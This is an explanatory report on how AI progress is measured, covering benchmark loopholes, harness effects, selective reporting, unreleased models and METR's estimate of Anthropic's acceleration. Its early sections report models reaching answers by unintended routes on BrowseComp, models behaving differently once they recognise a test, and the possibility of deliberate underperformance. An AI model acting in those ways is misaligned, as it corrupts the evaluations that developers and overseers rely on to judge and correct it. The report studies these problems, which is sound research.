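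A better solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this for some of Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. A multi-agent version of the model had reached 11 answers in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and re-ran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as failures would have understated what the model could do, though repeating a success without the loophole may be much harder on a long software task.

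Testers can also affect how often a model cheats. METR believes the rate depends partly on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the task, so a model's score might change because of a sentence in the instructions.

### Does a model perform differently when it recognises a test?

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. This distorts a result only if the model then acts differently from how it would in ordinary use.

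Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published the most direct recent measurement in November 2026, in a study that OpenAI cites in its account of how it tests its models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that they gave six models a safety test of whether an AI agent respects warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

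All six models did worse when they recognised a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although people usually worry that models will behave better. Performance seemed to depend a lot on what a model thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning identified the right aim, but only 22.8% of the time when they concluded that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. This makes some sense, since a model trying to resist planted instructions might well ignore a genuine warning.

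The study does not establish how much of the gap was due to evaluation awareness. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the test cases may have been harder. The models may also have identified the right aim more often in easier cases. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a related pattern in an open model, Qwen3-32B, whose compliance with requests was 24 to 46 points higher when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. Anthropic, however, reported that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8.

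Counting how often models mention being tested probably misses many cases of evaluation awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Yet a simple statistical method applied to the models' internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real conversations better than chance. That difference may not reflect awareness, though, because *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such methods mostly respond to the structured format typical of benchmark questions.

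The measured rate of evaluation awareness also depends on whether researchers can read the model's full reasoning or only summaries of it. In one experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of the full reasoning texts but in only 2.6% of the summaries. Outsiders who see only summaries would have found about half as many cases.

Asking a model directly avoids some of these problems. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which was which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. These results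 show that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether doing so changes their behaviour.

These studies provide little evidence about capability scores. A model that recognises a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems, so awareness alone should not help it much. Awareness can help if the model then looks for the answers. Li and colleagues cite Opus 4.6's behaviour on BrowseComp as an example of a model exploiting its knowledge that a task was a test. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports a warning from Anthropic that a model might also underperform deliberately, on human instructions or by its own choice.

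### Does better software make an old model better?

GPT-5.6 Sol scored either 13.3% or 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, depending on how the test was run. Whether to credit the model with the extra 25 points depends on what we want to measure.

OpenAI's argument implies that the gain counts as Sol's own capability but not as new progress. OpenAI trained Sol to use its earlier reasoning, and the official harness took that reasoning away. On this view, the new settings removed an obstacle, and 38.3% is the better estimate of what Sol could do from the start. A chart of progress should then show the gain at Sol's release date, which would make the later step to Astra look smaller.

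ARC Prize's Standard harness is meant to show what a model can do through the same minimal interface for every provider. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, including by deciding for itself what to write down. If so, the extra points measure Sol together with its software, and the model itself has not improved.

Whether a result should be credited to the model also depends on how much of the work the software does. Retaining a model's own reasoning adds no knowledge of the games, so OpenAI has a good case for crediting the result to Sol. The case is weaker when a harness supplies tools for the task. In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and the model wrote its own map readers and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model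 and its tools.

Sometimes an existing model can solve a problem, but nobody finds out until someone asks it the right question. After OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems, people gave one of them to models that were already public. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved the result in their ordinary chat interfaces. If they did so without finding the published proof, they had the ability before anyone knew to look for it. But it helps to know that a problem is within reach, and the people who first asked Astra did not know that.

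The distinction matters less to users, because they always use a model together with some software. If a new harness lets an existing model do twice as much, they benefit at once, even though no new model has been released. Observers who test each model only when it comes out will miss such gains, or credit them to the next model they test with the new harness. To avoid this, they have to retest older models with that harness.

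### What must a test report state?

A reader can compare two scores only by knowing the conditions behind each. Adamczewski and Bloom start from a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, and often leave out the costs and the amount of human help. The cases above add further details that a report needs to state:

- the exact model version, including whether it was a pre-release version, and its reasoning effort
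- which questions the model attempted, including the ones it failed, and whether they were public
- the harness, including its prompts, its tools, its internet access and what it keeps in memory
- the limits on money, tokens and time for each attempt, with the prices used to calculate the cost
- the number of attempts, and whether one success is enough or the score is an average
- any human guidance during the test
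- how the testers looked for cheating, how much they found and how they scored it
- the date when the model's training data ends, so that readers can tell whether it could have seen the answers

*About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026) covers several of these points for a related benchmark of open mathematics problems. Each model gets a Python tool, a command line and web search, with four runs per problem and up to a million tokens of output per run. Someone with another model could repeat the test under the same limits.

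A test can be unfair even when every model gets the same questions. Earlier researchers chose five questions for detecting evaluation awareness because they worked well on GPT-4.1, then used them on every model. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set can understate a model's awareness by up to 0.08 on their scale, which is more than half the distance between the weakest and strongest models in their study. They therefore chose the best questions for each model separately.

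A developer that tunes the test to each model knows its own model best and may put far more work into eliciting that model's abilities than a rival's. A common harness is better for ranking models under the same restrictions, while a tailored one gives a better estimate of what each model can do. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result on its leaderboard and labels them separately.

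## Who decides which results are published?

When a company launches a model, it chooses which test results to publish, and outsiders rarely know how many other tests it ran. The published results can therefore mislead even if the company states the harness, budget and number of attempts behind every score.

### From papers to launch announcements

Researchers used to report record benchmark scores mainly in peer-reviewed papers. Reviewers could ask for a missing comparison, but the process was slow, and the main AI conferences still take five to six months from submission to publication. The companies that build the leading models now announce their results in blog posts and press releases, without outside review.

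Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, listed by hand every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025, 231 benchmarks in all. The models came from 11 prominent developers, four of them Chinese and the rest American or European. The researchers left out technical reports and model cards, the longer documents that describe a model's tests and risks, because they wanted to study what companies advertise to the general public.

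The developers had few tests in common. Of the benchmarks, 146 (63%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (39%) for only one model. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once used it to show "cost-efficient intelligence".

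The 63% figure makes the field look more fragmented than it is, because it gives a test that one company used once the same weight as AIME. Companies also had little time to adopt tests released late in 2025. Still, more than half of the announcements left out even the most popular test, so a reader comparing two announcements may find few tests in common.

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use these benchmarks less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices", choosing them to tell a story of progress that helps sell the model.

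### Marketing or saturation?

A simpler explanation is that developers drop tests once they saturate. A company has little reason to report results on a test where every leading model scores 98%. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, staff say most benchmarks now last only months.

Some of the data from 2025 fit this explanation well. About 60% of the benchmarks had come out in 2024 or 2025. MMLU, an exam from 2020, was still the tenth most popular test overall, but it ranked first among fully open-source models and only 35th among closed ones. The closed models include most of the strongest, so the companies with least to learn from MMLU had mostly stopped using it.

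Saturation doesn't explain which tests the companies adopted instead. If they only wanted harder tests, we might expect them to settle on the same few. To some extent they did, since Humanity's Last Exam spread quickly. More than 60% of its mentions came after reviewers reported in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions.

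Developers also wrote some of the replacements. For 36 of the benchmarks, a developer reported its own model's score on a test it had helped create, and just over half of these tests came out in 2025. A company may have a good reason to write its own test, such as when the existing ones are too easy. But it chooses the questions and can see how its model does on them before deciding whether to publish.

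Both explanations can be true of the same decision, because a developer that drops a saturated test can replace it with one that favors its model. To find out how often this happens, researchers need scores on tests that developers did not choose.

Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated models' capabilities from two sets of benchmarks created since 2024. The first set had nine benchmarks for which at least one of eight large developers had reported results, and the second had ten for which none had. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, which is about two months of progress at the recent rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

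This is mild evidence against widespread selective reporting. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of its five authors, but the study's design is a more serious limitation. A test counted as reported if any of the developers had ever used it, so the comparison could easily miss a company that left its own worst result out of one launch.

A comparison for one model showed a much larger gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. On the tests DeepSeek had reported, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on the tests CAISI had committed to in advance, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows some of CAISI's results.

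| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (coding, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek's report did not include the last three tests, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek hid anything. CAISI had built two of them and had not released PortBench. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score. DeepSeek may have trained its model with the well-known public tests in mind, or the model may simply be weaker at the kinds of work CAISI tested. Either way, the choice of tests changed the model's estimated position by about six months. CAISI's choice also deserves some scrutiny, because CAISI works for a government that is competing with China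 in AI, and outsiders can't rerun a private test.

### Publishing the best of many

A company can also raise its published score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Some of the increase will be due to luck. If each version has an independent 50% chance of answering any question correctly on a 100-question test, the standard error of each score is 5 points. The table shows the best score we should expect.

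| Versions tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 27 | 60% |

With 27 versions, the company can expect to publish a gain of 10 points even though no version is better than any other. If it tested the top-scoring version again on new questions, the expected score would fall back to 50%.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same configuration 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% and averaged 69.4%, so publishing only the best run would have overstated the average by 7.4 points. Some of the variation came from the grading, because a language model writes new marking criteria for each run.

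In practice, versions of a model also differ in ability, so part of the gain from choosing the highest scorer is real. If the versions' true success rates in the example had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest scorer of ten would on average score about 61% and have a true success rate of about 55%. Roughly half of the gain would disappear in a new test.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

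The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of their models at once on Chatbot Arena, under anonymous labels, without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

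Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model to see how much luck could affect the results. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different candidate versions of a larger model. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

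LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. It also rejects a simulation in which private testing raised scores by 100 points or more, on the grounds that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. This objection is sound, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive.

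LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this kind of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, so the standard error was about 10. With errors that large, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's smaller figure implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes.

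Nobody outside Meta and LMArena can say how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions. In an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, readers of the launch results may have credited one model with a set of scores that no single version had achieved.

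New votes remove the luck from a score, but not the effect of choosing the version that voters like best. LMArena considers this effect a benefit, and The Decoder quotes its argument that models should be optimised for what millions of people prefer. Customers who want a pleasant assistant may agree, but the effect is more worrying for someone using the score to follow progress in general ability, because voters may prefer a version that is no better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more data from the site, its win rate on a related test doubled, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that the related test uses 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

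The site, now called Arena, still lets providers test multiple versions of a model and receive the results privately, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If a model was tested before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This removes most of the effect of luck on the score, but the policy does not require providers to disclose how many versions they tried.

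### How selection can hide a gain

Selective reporting usually makes a model look better, but it can also hide progress. If a company's score on a test of legal work rises from 5% to 30% while a rival scores 45%, the company may leave the test out of its announcement to avoid the comparison, and readers then miss a sixfold improvement. Models with few published scores can also be missing from the long-run record, since Ho and colleagues excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

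Companies may withhold other results because they are sensitive. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) finds that developers differed considerably in how they reported tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and suggests that security concerns may have discouraged them from giving some details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for these reports, lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems. When such a result is missing, readers can't tell whether the model did badly or did so well that the developer considered the details dangerous. One proposed remedy is for developers to state before testing which results would indicate a substantial increase in risk.

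Sometimes no result exists because nobody has written a test. Baack and colleagues found 12 benchmarks of strategic planning in the 2025 announcements, all published that year. If a model had become much better at planning in 2023, none of these tests would have existed to measure the improvement.

### What can independent testers correct?

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. That party was not always the developer, because the collection includes many results from public leaderboards. They could compare the same measure across organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

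*The novelty exposed* (2026) found a similar gap when it examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Only 8 included any evaluation by a third party, and only 8 reran the rival models under the same conditions. Another 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, so an apparent lead could come from a difference in set-up.

Organisations such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can correct much of this by running the same test on many companies' models. They can include tests that a developer left out and repeat runs to average out luck. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts.

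Independent results can also support a developer's claims. The Chinese company Z.ai called its GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

An independent score can be too low if the tester's harness suits the model badly. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

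Testers may also depend on the companies they check. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and the two organisations kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score. *The Benchmark Trap* adds that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI also takes some of the scores in its database from outside sources, so its capability index is based only partly on its own tests.

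Outside testers can usually run only models that developers have released, and they cannot recover the scores a company discarded before launch. Companies could make those omissions visible by publishing a list of planned tests before seeing any results, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. Reuel and colleagues included a field for such a plan in their records of 635 benchmarks, and the field was empty in every record.

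## What do unreleased models hide from outsiders?

Independent testers usually get a model only when its developer releases it, so public charts of AI progress place each model at its release date. By then, the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks or months. The charts therefore lack the newest models, which observers most need when judging whether progress has recently sped up.

### How a delay shifts or bends the trend

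Suppose a developer finishes a model every six months, and each scores 5 points more than the last on some index of ability, so the true rate of progress is 10 points a year. The table shows the month in which the public would see each model if the developer always waited three months to release a model, if the wait grew by two months with each model, and if it shrank by two months each time.

| Month finished | Index | Released, constant delay | Released, growing delay | Released, shrinking delay |
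|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 105 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 12 | 110 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| 18 | 115 | 21 | 25 | 21 |
| 24 | 120 | 27 | 33 | 25 |
| Apparent points a year | | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |

A constant delay moves the whole line to the right and leaves its slope alone. Outsiders are then always 2.5 points behind the developer. A growing delay makes progress look slower than it is, and a shrinking one makes it look faster. In general,

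apparent rate = true rate / (1 + change in delay per month)

In the example, the delay grows or shrinks by two months in every six, so progress appears to move at 3/4 of its true rate when the delay is growing and 1.5 times its true rate when the delay is shrinking. A company that starts releasing its models sooner after building them can therefore seem to have sped up by 50% when its research is going no faster than before.

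A developer can also skip a release. If it never releases the model it finished in month 12, the public sees a single 10-point gain where the developer saw two gains of 5 points. Outsiders can't tell from public scores alone whether a jump also happened inside the company.

### Delays that became known

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Outsiders know when training finished because OpenAI gave the date in documents it published at launch. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and ran on an older model, so the millions of people it impressed were using a model OpenAI had already surpassed. Some of them also used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft built it into the new version of Bing in February 2023 and confirmed this only on the day GPT-4 launched.

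Seven months was a fairly large gap by the standards of the time. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured for the period before April 2024, models would improve by about 0.2 units on their scale in seven months, a fifth of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The delay was shorter for Claude Mythos Preview, but its end is harder to date. Anthropic first used the model internally on 24 February 2026, according to its system card. In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much the model increased their output, according to The Decoder. The public first heard of the model late that month, when Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations. Someone plotting the model on a chart could reasonably use any of these dates, or wait for a general release.

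OpenAI disclosed an unreleased mathematics model by publishing the model's results. In October 2026, it published more than 700 manuscripts that the model had written, a month after announcing the model's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians could check the proofs, many of which came with versions in Lean, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the model or see how often it failed. By then, the model had existed for at least a month and was still unreleased.

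Anthropic also trained a model in 2022 that it never released. The Indian Express reports that METR's assessment of the company, published four years later, lists the model as "Unreleased 2022".

We can't tell from these cases how long a typical delay lasts. We know about them because a company chose to give a date, made a mistake or gave an outsider access. They would not include a model that a company trained, used and replaced without mentioning it.

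### Methods that stay secret

A company can also withhold a training method. This may hide more than withholding a model, because a better method can improve every model trained after it, while a model's score measures only what one system can do. If a developer normally triples its computing power each year, a method that makes training three times as efficient is equivalent to an extra year of that growth. The developer can have this method before it has trained any model with it.

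The public record has at least three dates for the arrival of reasoning models, marking a rumour, a product and a published method. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff were excited about an internal project called Q*. Ten months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, without explaining in detail how it had trained it. Outsiders got a full method for training a comparable model only in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published one with its R1 model.

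Computing power is easier to follow from outside because chips and data centres are expensive and hard to hide. But METR, in a passage that thezvi quotes, is confident that the recent speed-up at Anthropic "was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". The remaining explanations are better methods, better data, more staff and help from AI, which outsiders can barely measure.

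### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside account so far of what a company's unreleased models show about AI progress beyond what is publicly known. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to find out whether progress there had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop further acceleration.

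They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, headcounts, records of how much code each team wrote, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. thezvi reproduces the list, along with METR's statement that Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR did not test the unreleased models. It neither requested nor received access to them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR saw sample tasks, but it could not rerun them with its own harness or check for cheating as it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's scores.

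Three of the models were recent. Anthropic finished training what METR calls Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR needed a substitute for a release date to place them on a chart. Brinsa describes the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees as especially useful, because released and unreleased models both have such a date. Using it for every model on a chart would avoid the distortions in the example above.

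METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's broader judgement also draws on interviews and other internal evidence. Most of the team believe that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research usually gets harder as it advances and progress depends on growth in computing power, according to the German version of the report that Wood reposted as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast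 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### The trend with and without internal models

Anthropic had already published lower estimates of the speed-up than METR's 1.9 times. thezvi reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave 1.5 times or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The table compares these figures with METR's other estimates.

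| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's index with newer internal models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, the same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

A change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The internal models matter more for the shape of the trend because, as thezvi argues, they make a single jump at Mythos hard to believe.

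A few extra months can make it much easier to tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. In one scenario, that rate continues, but a model released six months later adds a one-time gain of 5 points. In the other, the rate doubles to 20 points a year from the start. Both scenarios give 110 after six months. After nine months, the first gives 112.5 and the second 115, and after a year, they give 115 and 120.

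The difference at nine months is too small to show which scenario is correct. In Epoch AI's public data, for example, the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from about 2.5 points below its score to 4.4 points above it. At twelve months the two scenarios are 5 points apart, and several models that all lie near the higher line would be fairly good evidence for it. An outsider who gets each model three months late has only the nine-month data when the developer has the twelve-month data.

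### Is there no acceleration in public data?

Public data do show some lasting acceleration. Epoch AI's index began rising faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began growing faster later that year. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures of progress since 2023. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

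METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after that change. The dispute is about whether progress sped up again from late 2025, and the public record on this is much less clear. The best public score on Epoch AI's index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, by about 14 points a year, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that put Mythos on that trend. On Anthropic's own index, however, Mythos was well above the earlier trend, with more than eight months' worth of progress in the two months since Claude Opus 4.6.

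The two indexes can disagree and both be right, because the public one tracks the best model from any company, while METR's 1.9 describes Anthropic alone. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic had been improving by 10 points a year and the leaders by 14. If Anthropic then sped up to 19, its own rate would have risen 1.9 times, but someone following the best public model would eventually see a rise of less than 1.4 times. METR's actual estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

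According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two readings of that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores would be the better guide to real progress. The public data aren't enough to determine which reading is right.

The claim therefore holds only for someone who looked at nothing but the scores of public models. Until the autumn of 2026, that person had no strong reason to believe in a second acceleration. But Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5 was also public. Readers of the company's documents could have known about the acceleration six weeks before METR's report, if they trusted a developer's figure from an index they could not recalculate.

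Anthropic had been less forthcoming in August. Its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

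Both versions may be accurate, but a reader of the public one, which put the number below 2, could easily have imagined 1.3 rather than a number just below 2. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of METR's report and the policy.

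### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but describes that figure as very uncertain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no agreed view on the question. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and the 80% is a share of the extra speed, then AI adds 0.8 times the old rate and everything else adds 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

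Some of the evidence is self-reported. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees voted with emoji on how much faster they worked with AI. In October, their average answer for the best internal model was about 12 times, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls very little weight.

Even if every employee really worked 12 times as fast, the company's models might improve only twice as fast. Suppose an experiment takes five days of a researcher's work and then five days of waiting for a training run to finish. Working 12 times as fast cuts the researcher's five days to less than half a day but doesn't shorten the wait, so the experiment takes 5.4 days instead of 10, which is 1.8 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with many others.

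The amount of code that staff produce is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. In a research note, Thomas Kwa of METR argues from this figure that AI coding tools alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). He assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and said that code written by Claude in late 2025 was somewhat worse than code written by people.

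The interviews gave METR some idea of how AI might speed up research. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Staff generally described AI as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

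The 80% estimate is hard to reconcile with the timing of the speedup. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began. Suppose the extra speed then was 0.9 times the old rate, and those causes supplied half of it, or 0.45. If they now supply only a fifth of the extra speed, as the estimate implies, either their contribution has shrunk to about 0.18 times the old rate, or total progress has risen to more than three times the old rate. A mixture of the two is possible, because the effect of a burst of hiring could fade, and METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently increased further. But a better training method discovered in 2025 would still be helping, and readers have no way to find out whether one was discovered.

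### What the index may get wrong

According to Brinsa, METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up includes the uncertainty in each model's score but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to use. The interval also assumes a particular distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions, most of which METR found fit the data about equally well, give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9.

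The ratio between two average rates depends on the choice of scale, as it does with the Epoch index and METR's time horizons, and that choice includes an assumption about task difficulty. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's belief in a figure near 2 must therefore rest partly on its other evidence, much of which Anthropic removed from the published report.

The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was 20% below the rate the company could normally have achieved, a measured speed-up of 1.9 times would be only about 1.5 times relative to that normal rate.

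The index mostly contains tasks whose answers are easy to check, so its scores may rise faster than general usefulness does. METR also lists reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including evidence that growth in the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' real-world effects. METR doesn't claim to know which error is larger.

Outsiders can't rebuild Anthropic's version of the index to check it. Epoch AI publishes its data, so anyone can drop a benchmark from its version and fit the curve again. Todd thinks Anthropic's version probably draws on a larger set of internal tests. That could make it more precise, and private questions are less likely to end up in training data, but Anthropic also controls the tests used to measure its own models.

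### What readers must take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the public version. Under their agreement, METR could disclose the cuts and say whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

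The missing evidence affects almost every conclusion in dispute. Readers can see the estimate of 1.9 and the range of alternatives, but have to trust METR that the rest of its evidence points towards 2 rather than 1.1, and that AI is now the main cause. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's finding that no shortage of data, computing power or new ideas is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR lacks confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

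Even the people with access to the hidden evidence did not settle the question. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Publishing all of it would probably not have produced agreement either, but it would have let outsiders with other views try to interpret the evidence themselves.

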